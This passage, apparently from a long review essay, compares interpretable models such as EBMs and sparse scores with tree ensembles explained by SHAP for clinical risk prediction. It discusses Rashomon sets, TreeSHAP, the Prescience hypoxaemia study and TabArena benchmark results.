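In his talk slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes such treatment effects as ubiquitous in medical data. Whether such an effect is an error depends on the model's purpose. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care should keep the 5%, while a doctor deciding who needs care should not use it. That distinction can't be calculated from the table, so Caruana wants people with medical knowledge to read the model and edit it.

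The best-known example is a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. Caruana (2017) recalls that readable rules revealed the pattern, which a neural network trained for the same task had probably learned too. Even if the researchers could remove the asthma effect from the network, they could not know what other bad patterns it contained.

This reasoning does not require readable models to be as accurate as ensembles. In an earlier talk abstract, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, Caruana accepted that boosted trees and random forests were usually more accurate than models people could understand, but by 2022 thought this trade-off no longer held for tabular data. Even if it did, a hospital might reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate model that its doctors could repair.

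The argument assumes that experts will recognise a bad pattern when they see one. Post-hoc methods might also reveal the same pattern in an ensemble. Rudin concedes something similar about a neural network that had learned to recognise the word "portable" on chest X-rays, and thinks that either an interpretable or an explained model would have revealed the problem. The EBM's advantage is clearer after the pattern is found, when someone has to change the model.

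### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin's claim about accuracy would be more convincing with a reason why simple models should do so well. The reason that Rudin and colleagues propose concerns the number of good models a dataset allows. They define the Rashomon set as every model in a class whose error is within a small margin θ of the lowest achievable:

Rashomon set = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(best model in F) + θ }

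F is the class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. If the best tree misclassifies 20% of patients and θ is 1 percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class in the set. Breiman took the name "Rashomon" from a 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues illustrate the idea with 23 columns of credit data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. Boosted trees predicted loan defaults with an AUC of 0.789, logistic regression with 0.801 and a two-layer additive model with 0.806. These differences are well within the variation between test samples. Yet the models relied on different information. Shuffling an external risk estimate raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% and that of logistic regression by 2%. Shuffling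 a measure of revolving debt raised the loss of the boosted trees by only 3% and that of logistic regression by 23%.

When there are many good models, some are likely to be simple. Suppose 1% of all complex models are good, and 500 simple models are scattered among them at random. The chance that none of the 500 is good is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. If only 0.01% of the complex models are good, that chance rises to 95%.

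*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) also gives a geometric argument, because simple models are not scattered at random. Suppose every complex model lies within a fixed distance of a simple one, just as every point in a country might lie within a kilometre of a post box. Then a Rashomon set that contains a full ball of that radius must contain a simple model, and one with room for four separate balls must contain at least four. A long, thin Rashomon set might contain none.

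The theorem requires that every good complex model have a simple model close to it, and that a small change in a model cause only a small change in its error. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that analysts cannot easily verify most of the conditions for real datasets. In the theorem, "simple" means belonging to a smaller or less flexible class of models, so a doctor may still be unable to read a simple model.

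### How noise enlarges the set

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain why so many datasets have large Rashomon sets. Noise here means randomness in the outcome, so two patients with identical recorded data may fare differently. Death and readmission are noisy because they depend on events the dataset doesn't record.

If a model misclassifies 10% of patients and random noise then flips a fifth of the outcomes, its error rises to 26%, and the variance of its error on a single patient rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Results on the training patients then predict results on new patients less reliably, and complex models start to fit the noise. An analyst who notices this during validation will switch to smaller trees or stronger restrictions, and a larger share of the models in that simpler class performs close to the best one.

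| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Noisy outcomes make measured error more variable | Proof for several kinds of noise |
| Training results then predict new results less well | A looser mathematical bound, and experiments on four datasets |
| Analysts respond by choosing simpler models | Simulations in which validation chose shallower trees |
| Good models make up a larger share of a simpler class | Proof for decision trees under assumptions, and measurements on 19 datasets |
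| A large set contains simple models | Proof under the two conditions of the 2019 theorem |

The researchers directly prove that noise raises the Rashomon ratio in only one case, a form of linear regression with noise in the features rather than the outcomes. They acknowledge that experiments, more than theory, support the general link. In one experiment, they flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets and counted every good small tree. On average, the count rose as they flipped more outcomes.

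The fourth step in the table compares simple models only with the best model in their own class, which could still be worse than an ensemble. Analysts' validation results on their own dataset provide the evidence that the simple class is good enough. The bound in the second step also tightens as the number of patients grows, so noise is a weaker reason to simplify for a hospital network with millions of records than for a clinic with a few thousand.

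In the 2019 experiments, Semenova and colleagues estimated the Rashomon ratio for 38 datasets. On the datasets where it was largest, five algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees, had results within about 5% of one another. They call such correlations evidence for their theory, "though not proof of" it. As a practical test, they suggest running several standard algorithms and, if all do about equally well, taking that as a sign that a simple model is worth looking for.

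Their margin was also 5%, which may be too generous for medicine. If 10% of patients die and the best model misclassifies 6%, a model that predicts survival for everyone misclassifies 10% and still belongs to the Rashomon set. With such a margin, a doctor can infer little from membership about whether a model can identify the patients in danger.

Rudin's 2025 essay overstates the evidence here by calling it clear, both empirically and theoretically, that there is no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for noisy outcomes. The theory gives a good reason to look for an accurate simple model, but it can't guarantee that one exists for a particular hospital's data.

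Rudin, Zhong and colleagues note that a finished ensemble always gives the same prediction for the same row, so its predictions are not noisy. A simple model trained to imitate the ensemble will therefore usually lose some accuracy in reproducing those predictions. But the same kind of simple model, trained on the patients' actual outcomes, may predict those outcomes as well as the ensemble does.

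### Sparse rules or dozens of curves

Rudin often wants models much smaller than an EBM. The 2018 paper recommends searching for the model that minimises its error plus a penalty for size:

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. One such search produced three rules, which predict arrest within two years for anyone who is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. Rudin also favours scores that add up a few whole-number points, which doctors have long built by hand.

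A small model is easy to work through by hand and less exposed to typing errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake. The chance is 37% for an EBM with 46 columns and 5% for a five-item score. This argument, which Rudin uses against black boxes, applies to any model with many inputs, including an interpretable one.

Caruana gives nearly the opposite advice. He recommends training the EBM on every available column, including those likely to cause trouble, without selecting features first. The model should become "as biased as it can be", and experts then delete or edit the offending terms. If an analyst dropped a troublesome column before training, related columns could absorb some of its effect, and nobody would see it. A five-item score may therefore be easy to read and still contain a treatment effect from a column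 it left out.

The disagreement arises partly because people read models for different reasons. A short score suits a doctor who has to apply it and explain it to a patient, while a full EBM suits a team searching its data for unexpected patterns. A hospital could train the EBM first and use what it learns to build the score.

Rudin's later work is more favorable to additive models. The 2025 essay classes GAMs as simple if they fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, and argues that sparse GAMs and sparse decision trees are enough for most noisy problems. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues recommend starting with a sparse GAM and moving to a GA2M, the form an EBM fits, only for datasets that need more complexity. Their sparse GAM for the FICO data has 11 curves, no maps and an AUC of 0.790. By that standard, an EBM with 46 curves and 138 maps would be used only when simpler interpretable models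 are not enough.

### When Rudin would allow a black box

In a 2018 paper, Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling one anyway could count as false advertising. Under a weaker proposal, organisations could introduce black boxes but must report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. Rudin warns that the stricter rule, applied too broadly, could discourage companies from working on useful problems.

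The stricter rule depends on what counts as equal performance. A regulator would have to decide whether an AUC advantage of 0.01 justifies a black box, and whether the seller had seriously tried to build an interpretable model. Under the weaker rule, the comparison would be published and hospitals would judge whether the advantage justifies the black box, but someone would still have to check that the seller had not tuned the interpretable model carelessly.

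In 2018 Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. In 2024 Rudin, Zhong and colleagues recommended interpretable models by default for many high-stakes decisions, except when a model is 100% accurate, when nobody needs a reason for the output (as in outlining organs in a scan), or when an interpretable model isn't practical to build. They also advised analysts to train black boxes first, to find out what accuracy the interpretable model has to match.

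## The case for explaining a tree ensemble after training

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee developed SHAP at the University of Washington. Like Rudin and Caruana, they think doctors need reasons as well as predictions, but they would train the most accurate model available, usually a tree ensemble, and then calculate how much each feature contributed to each prediction. If doctors can rely on that calculation, a hospital has less reason to limit itself to interpretable models.

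In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) call a model interpretable if people can understand how it uses its features to make predictions. An ensemble with good explanations meets this definition, even though nobody can read its trees. They compared boosted trees with linear models and neural networks on three medical tasks: predicting deaths over 20 years, progression to kidney failure within four years, and the length of hospital procedures. Boosted trees were the most accurate on all three. The comparison didn't include an additive model with curves, so it doesn't show whether boosted trees would beat an EBM.

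### How a simple model can mislead

Lundberg and colleagues also argue that a simple model can be harder to learn from than an ensemble if it doesn't fit the data. They tested this on the records of 14,407 Americans with 79 features each. They kept the real features but replaced the outcome with a simulated risk that depended only on age and body mass index (BMI):

log-odds = line for age + (1 − p) × line for BMI + p × U-shaped curve for BMI

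As *p* rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the effect of BMI gradually changed from a straight line to a U shape. At first, logistic regression was slightly more accurate than boosted trees. As the curve became stronger, logistic regression became less accurate than the trees and gave more and more weight to features that had no part in the simulated risk. The boosted trees relied only on age and BMI throughout.

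The extra weight arose because a straight line cannot follow a U shape. Suppose some laboratory result tends to be high in both very thin and very heavy people. Logistic regression can use that result to make up for the curve it cannot fit. Although the coefficients describe the model perfectly, a doctor who reads them will wrongly conclude that the laboratory result matters in its own right.

This is a good argument against logistic regression without curves, but a weak one against EBMs. The simulated risk is the sum of a line and a curve, which is exactly what a GAM can fit. The tuning program could even have chosen trees with a single split, which would have made the boosted model a GAM. Both models also learned from the exact simulated probabilities, not from random deaths, so the boosted trees had no noise to overfit. With real outcomes, the trees would probably have used some irrelevant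 features too.

The same problem could affect an EBM if the outcome depended on three features jointly, or on a pair that the FAST ranking had missed. The curves of related features might then absorb part of the missing effect, though the simulation didn't test this.

### Partial dependence plots and LIME

Friedman's 1999 paper on gradient boosting also introduced the partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To find the plot's height at a BMI of 30, the program sets every patient's BMI to 30, keeps the other columns unchanged, runs the model on the altered rows and averages the predictions. It then repeats this for other BMI values.

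For a GAM, a partial dependence plot of the risk score has the same shape as the feature's own curve. For an ensemble, the plot shows an average that can hide differences between patients. If a drug raises the score by 1 in half of the patients and doesn't change it in the rest, the plot shows a rise of 0.5, the same as if the drug raised everyone's score by 0.5.

LIME explains one prediction at a time by approximating the model with a linear one around that case (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*). It creates many altered versions of a patient's row, runs the black box on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

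LIME's results depend on how quickly its weights fall with distance and how strongly it penalises complicated explanations. It sets both by rules of thumb, and the contributions it assigns to features may not add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number per feature. They showed that only one choice of those numbers satisfies three reasonable requirements, and they called the result SHAP.

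### Shapley values

SHAP uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction. The program starts with the average, as if it knew nothing about the patient. It then reveals the patient's features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the expected prediction. The change depends on the order, so the program averages over all possible orders:

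φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the credit for feature *i*, and *M* is the number of features. The sum covers every group *S* of the other features, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of features in the group. v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

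Suppose a model has two independent yes-or-no features, A and B, each present in half of the patients. The score is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.25. Once the program knows that a patient has A, the expected score is 0.5, because half of such patients also have B. The same is true if it learns about B first. For a patient with both features, the two orders give:

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
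|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 |
| B, then A | 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The average score plus the two credits is 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1, the patient's score. Without A, the score would fall by 1, not by A's credit of 0.375, because the model needs both features. SHAP divides the gap between this patient's score and the average among the features, which doesn't show how much the score would change if one feature changed.

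An EBM trained on the same data would show +0.25 on the curve for each of A and B, and +0.25 on the map for the pair. SHAP gives each feature its own 0.25 plus half of the map's value. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced SHAP interaction values, which report the pair's contribution separately. In this example, they recover the same three contributions as the EBM.

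### The three requirements

Lundberg and Lee's first requirement, local accuracy, is that the credits and the average prediction must add up to the model's prediction for the patient. Missingness means that a feature with no information for the patient gets no credit. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are known, that feature's credit must not fall.

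Consistency is easier to understand from a method that lacks it. An older method, named after its inventor Saabas, follows a patient's path down each tree and credits every split with the change in the average prediction. The 2018 paper compares two small trees that predict a risk score from fever and cough, with equal numbers of patients in each of the four combinations. Tree 1 gives 80 to patients with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else. Tree 2 adds 10 for anyone with a cough. For a patient with both symptoms, the credits are:

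| Method | Cough, tree 1 | Cough, tree 2 | Fever, tree 1 | Fever, tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 40 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| SHAP | 30 | 35 | 30 | 30 |

Cough matters more in tree 2, yet its Saabas credit falls from 40 to 25 because tree 2 splits on cough first, and the Saabas method gives less credit to early splits in trees like these. SHAP averages over both orders of the features, so the credit it gives cough rises. When the researchers showed tree 1 to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the features, the most common answer was an equal split, which matches SHAP.

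The 2019 paper also compared eight explanation methods on 21 measures, and SHAP for trees did best overall. Some measures test speed, local accuracy and consistency, which SHAP for trees has by design. Others depend less on its design, such as keeping only the features an explanation ranks highest and checking how much of the prediction remains.

### What it means for a feature to be missing

The three requirements determine a single set of credits only after someone has decided how to calculate v(S). This decision is necessary because a trained ensemble normally needs a value in every column, including those outside S. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average prediction among patients who share the known values. This average is hard to estimate because few patients in a hospital table will match on 20 features at once. Lundberg and Lee therefore approximate it by treating the features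 as independent and filling the unknown columns with values from other patients.

The choice matters when features are related. Suppose a model's score is A, which is 1 for half of the patients and 0 for the other half, and column B is an exact copy of A that the model never uses. For a patient with A = 1, the gap to explain is 0.5. Under the original definition, learning B reveals A, so each column gets 0.25. If the program fills in A from other patients, learning B changes nothing, so A gets 0.5 and B gets zero. The first answer describes the information in the columns, while the second describes what the model uses. Both satisfy the three requirements, and the choice between them is central to later criticism of SHAP.

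### How TreeSHAP avoids checking every group

With 100 features, the Shapley formula covers about 10³⁰ groups of features. For most kinds of model, the program can only sample some of these groups, so the credit each feature gets varies from run to run. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the structure of trees to calculate the whole sum.

To find v(S) for one tree, the program follows the patient down from the top. At a split on a known feature, it takes the patient's branch. At a split on an unknown feature, it takes both branches and weights each by the share of training patients who took it, so a branch taken by 30% gets a weight of 0.3. The expected prediction, v(S), is the weighted average of the values at the leaves it reaches.

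A leaf's weight depends only on the features that appear on the path to it. If the tree is ten levels deep, at most ten features appear on that path, and the other 90 can't affect the leaf. The Shapley formula gives the same weight to all groups of equal size, so the program can keep one running total for each size instead of listing every group of those ten features. It updates the totals at every split. At the leaf, it removes each feature from the totals in turn to find what that feature added. A feature's Shapley value for a sum of trees is the sum of its values for each tree, so the program can handle the trees separately and add up the results.

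If *T* is the number of trees, *L* the largest number of leaves in a tree, *D* the greatest depth and *M* the number of features, the two running times are:

- Checking every group: proportional to T × L × 2^M
- TreeSHAP: proportional to T × L × D²

TreeSHAP explained a prediction in 0.08 seconds for a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features. In the kidney study, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to produce comparably stable feature attributions, and more than three years for the interaction values.

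### Two versions of TreeSHAP

The method just described is called path-dependent because its weights for unknown features come from the training patients on each path. The 2019 paper added another version, now usually called interventional. It compares the patient with one background patient at a time, fills in the unknown features with the background patient's values, and averages the results. Its running time is proportional to T × *R* × L, where *R* is the number of background patients, and the researchers used 200. It can also explain the model's error for each patient, which the path-dependent version cannot do exactly.

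Both versions give 0.375 in the example with two independent features, but they can differ when features are correlated. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have both A and B, 40 have neither, 10 have only A and 10 have only B. The score is again 1 only for patients with both features, so the average is 0.4 and the gap to explain is 0.6.

| Version | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree splits on A first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
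| Path-dependent, tree splits on B first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Interventional | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The two trees make identical predictions. If the tree splits on A first, only patients with A reach the split on B, and 40 of those 50 have B. Learning A therefore raises the expected score to 0.8, while learning B raises it only to 0.5. The interventional version gives the same credits for both trees because it uses only the model's predictions. Both versions are exact, but they define a missing feature differently, so a clinical paper needs to state which version it used.

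### From single patients to the whole model

A doctor who wants to understand the whole model can calculate SHAP values for every patient and plot them together. The simplest plot ranks features by the average size of their credits. Like the default ranking in an EBM, it can give a low rank to a feature that matters a great deal for a few people. Lundberg and colleagues therefore recommend a summary plot, which has a row for each feature and a dot for each patient, placed according to the credit. In their model of deaths over 20 years, many laboratory results had a long tail of dots on the high-risk side, meaning that they greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people but hardly affected it for most.

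A dependence plot shows one feature's values along the bottom and its SHAP values up the side. It looks like an EBM curve, except that patients with the same feature value can appear at different heights, which is a sign of an interaction. In the example with two independent features, A's SHAP value for a patient with A is 0.375 if B is also present and 0.125 if not. In the mortality model, a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. SHAP interaction values also showed that the difference in risk between men and women was largest at about age 60.

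After a hospital starts using a model, explaining its errors can reveal faults. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model of procedure length on one year of hospital data, ran it on the next three years, and deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through. The average error showed nothing unusual, but a plot of the error that SHAP assigned to room 6 changed abruptly. The same kind of plot exposed a temporary fault in the records of general anaesthesia that nobody had noticed, and showed that a column for atrial fibrillation was gradually becoming misleading as treatment changed. Post-hoc explanation can help in this way even if nobody understands the whole model. A hospital could use the same approach to monitor an EBM.

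### Prescience and low blood oxygen during surgery

Anaesthetists try to prevent hypoxaemia, or low blood oxygen, but the usual monitor only shows a drop once it has begun. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues built a system, Prescience, to warn them earlier (*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, 2017; final version 2018). According to the University of Washington, anaesthetists had told the team that a prediction alone wasn't enough and that they also wanted the reasons for it.

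The data came from 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. One boosted-tree model used 3,797 features to predict, before surgery, whether blood oxygen saturation would fall to 92% or lower at any time during the procedure. The other used 3,905 features, including recent monitor readings, to predict a drop in the next five minutes. The second model, trained on about 8 million time points, was clearly more accurate than a linear model. The first had about 42,000 training cases and was only slightly better than its linear counterpart.

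Prescience displayed the patient's odds of hypoxaemia relative to normal, together with the main reasons. In one example, the odds were 2.4 times normal:

0.75 (normal pulse) × 1.4 (low volume of air per breath) × 1.9 (high BMI) × 1.2 (other factors) ≈ 2.4

Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, so these factors are SHAP values in another form. TreeSHAP didn't exist yet, and Prescience estimated the values by sampling, which took less than five seconds. It also combined related columns, such as several averages of the same monitor reading, into one factor.

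To test the system, the researchers replayed recorded cases to five anaesthetists, who estimated the risk in 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during surgery. Each anaesthetist had help from Prescience on about half of the cases and never saw the same case both with and without it. The AUCs were:

| Prediction | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
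| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The anaesthetists made better predictions with Prescience's help, but they always saw its risk estimate and explanation together, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. An anaesthetist who ignored the explanation and copied the estimate would have matched Prescience alone, which did better than the assisted group. Lundberg and colleagues note that when anaesthetists departed from the estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The explanations may have persuaded some of them to trust a good estimate, or given others a reason to depart from it. Measuring the effect of the explanations would require a third group that saw the estimate alone.

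An explanation might also help an anaesthetist choose a treatment, which the study didn't measure. An anaesthetist who learns that shallow breathing is raising the risk can increase the volume of each breath, whereas the number alone doesn't indicate which treatment to use. The participants only made forecasts from recordings, so nobody's treatment changed, and the researchers called for trials during live surgery.

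The study's best-known figure, that Prescience could help anaesthetists anticipate 2.4 million more hypoxaemia episodes a year in the United States, rests partly on an assumption. Lundberg and colleagues assumed that anaesthetists currently anticipate 15% of episodes and estimated that Prescience could raise this to 30%. They suggested that many of the additional episodes might be preventable. The university's news release went further than the evidence by saying that anaesthetists could "anticipate and prevent" 2.4 million more cases.

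The treatment effects that worry Caruana also appeared in Prescience. Its partial dependence plot showed a higher risk of hypoxaemia for patients breathing very high concentrations of oxygen, probably because anaesthetists give more oxygen to patients already in trouble. The researchers couldn't identify every intervention in the records, so they proposed that clear explanations would let anaesthetists notice when a prediction depended on their own actions. This approach requires each anaesthetist to recognise the problem during an operation and mentally adjust the risk, whereas Caruana would have experts correct the model once, before anyone uses it.

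### XGBoost and SHAP in clinical research

XGBoost, the program behind Prescience's models, is a fast and popular implementation of gradient boosting. Its developers built TreeSHAP into it in 2018, so a researcher who has trained a model can explain it with little extra work. Using the two together has since become routine. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a systematic review of 44 journal articles from several fields, found that SHAP was the most common method for explaining predictions, often together with XGBoost or random forests. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026), a review of prediction models for anaesthesia, calls SHAP the dominant method but found that most models for predicting delirium came with no explanation.

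In *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, Karim, Kim and Jeong (2026) used the first 24 hours of vital signs from 51,598 intensive-care admissions to predict later death in hospital. They compared five kinds of model, found that XGBoost had the highest AUC, at 0.803, and explained that model with SHAP. Other researchers have used XGBoost and SHAP to predict mild cognitive impairment in older Chinese patients and the response of breast cancer to treatment before surgery. Many such papers call their models "interpretable", a word that Rudin reserves for models people can read directly.

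SHAP does not make up for a model's weaknesses. Karim and colleagues explained a model that, at the usual cut-off of 50%, identified only 9% of the patients who died. A lower cut-off found more of them but raised more false alarms. *Development and validation of a cardiometabolic multimorbidity prediction model* used SHAP to rank the most influential features of an XGBoost model whose AUC was 0.820 on the training patients but only 0.694 on the validation patients, a sign of overfitting. SHAP can describe an overfitted model exactly, including the chance patterns it has learned, but its plots do not distinguish those patterns from real ones.

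Researchers also sometimes explain a different model from the one that predicts best. In *Predicting Hungry Bone Syndrome with Interpretable Machine Learning*, a study of a complication of parathyroid surgery, a random forest scored highest, but the researchers applied SHAP to an XGBoost model because they considered it better suited to separating main effects from interactions. They also trained that model with different settings from the XGBoost model whose accuracy they reported. The random forest ranked the features in a similar order, but the researchers warn that the sizes of the SHAP values may not carry over to the random forest or the other XGBoost model. Lundberg and Lee argue that post-hoc explanation lets a hospital use its most accurate model and still get exact reasons for its predictions, but this study computed its SHAP values for a different model.

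## How much accuracy an additive model gives up

A hospital has good reason to use a black-box ensemble and explain its predictions afterwards only if the ensemble is noticeably more accurate than an EBM. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but only comparisons across many datasets can settle the question. Several now exist, and they show that EBMs usually give up very little accuracy on yes-or-no outcomes but often a substantial amount on numerical ones.

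### Early comparisons

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues compared GA2M, the model form an EBM fits, with two kinds of ensemble and with logistic regression. One task was to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and the other was to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. The AUCs were:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
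| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

On pneumonia, GA2M's AUC was about 0.008 higher than that of the boosted trees, which may be no more than chance. The test set had 4,352 patients, of whom roughly 10% died. For a sample like that, an AUC near 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.011, which is how much it would typically shift with different patients. The standard error of the difference between two models is smaller because both are tested on the same patients, and it shrinks further the more similarly they rank them. It would be 0.007 if the two AUCs had a correlation of 0.8 across samples, and 0.0035 if the correlation were 0.95. Researchers usually look for a difference of about two standard errors, so GA2M's lead is convincing only if the two models ranked the patients very similarly. The result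 is therefore weak evidence that GA2M was better than the ensembles, though it is good evidence that it was not much worse.

On readmission, GA2M and the boosted trees performed almost equally well, and both did clearly better than logistic regression. But LogitBoost is older than XGBoost, so neither result shows how an additive model compares with the boosted trees hospitals would use now.

When Nori and colleagues introduced InterpretML in 2019, they reported that EBMs did about as well as random forests and boosted trees on five datasets, with the programs at their default settings. Later results show that boosted trees gain much more from tuning than EBMs do, so using the defaults favoured the EBM.

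### Comparisons on many datasets

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with random forests, two boosted-tree programs, two neural networks, single decision trees and linear or logistic regression, tuning every model first. They did 68,500 runs on 20 datasets, half with numerical outcomes and half with yes-or-no outcomes. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This rules out the idea that only black boxes can be accurate, but a hospital could still lose accuracy by choosing a GAM for its own data.

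*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) used far more datasets, 137 with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes, but compared only interpretable models. On numerical outcomes, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best, and linear models came last. On yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a slight lead, but the scores of most methods overlapped and no stable ranking emerged. The study supports choosing an EBM over other interpretable models, especially for numerical outcomes, but it doesn't measure how far an EBM falls behind an ensemble.

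The most informative comparison is *TabArena*, a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) started with 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51. They discarded duplicates, artificial data, tables made from images, datasets with fewer than 500 training rows, and others that did not represent a real prediction task. They trained 16 kinds of model, trying the default settings and 200 random combinations of settings for most of them. The EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to try, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain its results.

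For each kind of model, Erickson and colleagues reported the default version, the best tuned version, and a weighted average of several tuned versions. The average usually did best. But a single set of curves can't exactly represent the averaged probabilities of several EBMs, so a hospital that wants to read its model should expect slightly lower accuracy than the averaged EBM's.

### What an Elo rating measures

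TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system best known from chess. Each dataset serves as a match between every pair of models, and the more accurate model wins. The difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

A model rated 400 points above another should beat it about 91% of the time. Erickson and colleagues set the scale by rating an untuned random forest at 1,000. The table below gives the ratings from their 2025 paper and from the leaderboard of 10 June 2026, as reproduced in Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*. All ratings are for the averaged versions except that of TabPFN-3, a newer kind of model that ran with default settings.

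| Model | 2025 paper | June 2026 | EBM's expected share of wins, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | – | 1,673 | 9% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 1,433 | 28% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,446 | 1,375 | 36% |
| EBM | 1,292 | 1,272 | – |
| Random forest | 1,201 | 1,171 | 64% |

The EBM is clearly less accurate than boosted trees and clearly more accurate than random forests. A hospital that switched from a random forest to an EBM would therefore gain accuracy more often than not.

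Ratings from different dates are not directly comparable. LightGBM's rating fell 99 points in a year although its listed training time did not change, which suggests that the same runs were being compared with stronger models.

In the 2025 ratings, EBMs were more competitive at default settings because they gained less from tuning and averaging. With defaults, the EBM was rated 1,202, nearly level with LightGBM at 1,206 and XGBoost at 1,229. Tuning and averaging then added 326 points for LightGBM, 217 for XGBoost and only 90 for the EBM. A research team with no time for tuning would lose little by choosing the EBM over either of the other two.

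Elo measures how often a model wins, not by how much. LightGBM's lead of 161 points in June 2026 means it should win about 72% of comparisons with the EBM. The lead would be the same whether it won those comparisons by 0.001 in AUC or by 0.1. A hospital needs to know the size of the difference, which can't be worked out from the ratings.

### The size of the gap

Erickson and colleagues also published the results for each dataset, which make it possible to compare the EBM with LightGBM directly:

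| Outcome | Datasets | EBM level or ahead | EBM's median disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 30 | 10 | 0.002 in AUC |
| Three or more classes | 8 | 3 | 7% higher log loss |
| Number | 13 | 1 | 10% higher error |

For yes-or-no outcomes, which most clinical risk models predict, the typical gap is very small. LightGBM beats the EBM in two-thirds of the comparisons, but by more than 0.01 on only three datasets. The EBM beats the random forest on 23 of the 30 datasets.

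For numerical outcomes, the gap is large enough to matter. If LightGBM's predictions of length of stay were typically off by 2 days, an EBM with the median disadvantage would typically be off by 2.2 days. The EBM's error was more than 20% higher than LightGBM's on three of the 13 datasets.

Only a few of the 51 datasets are medical. The results on five of them, again for the averaged versions, were:

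| Task | Rows | Measure | EBM | Random forest | XGBoost | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 768 | AUC (higher is better) | 0.840 | 0.830 | 0.832 | 0.837 |
| Readmission of diabetes patients | 71,518 | AUC (higher is better) | 0.665 | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.672 |
| Health insurance expenses | 1,338 | Error (lower is better) | 4,499 | 4,630 | 4,520 | 4,512 |
| Complications of heart attack | 1,699 | Log loss (lower is better) | 0.445 | 0.474 | 0.440 | 0.453 |
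| Maternal health risk | 1,014 | Log loss (lower is better) | 0.557 | 0.448 | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The EBM had the best result of the four models on two tasks and was close to the best on two more. On maternal health risk, which has three levels, it did much worse than all three ensembles. Its log loss, the average of −log(*p*) where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct level, was 0.557. That corresponds to a typical probability of 57%, against 63% for LightGBM. Even a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar patients in the training data, did better than the EBM, with a log loss of 0.490. The risk level in this table probably depends on combinations of several measurements that the EBM's curves and pair maps miss.

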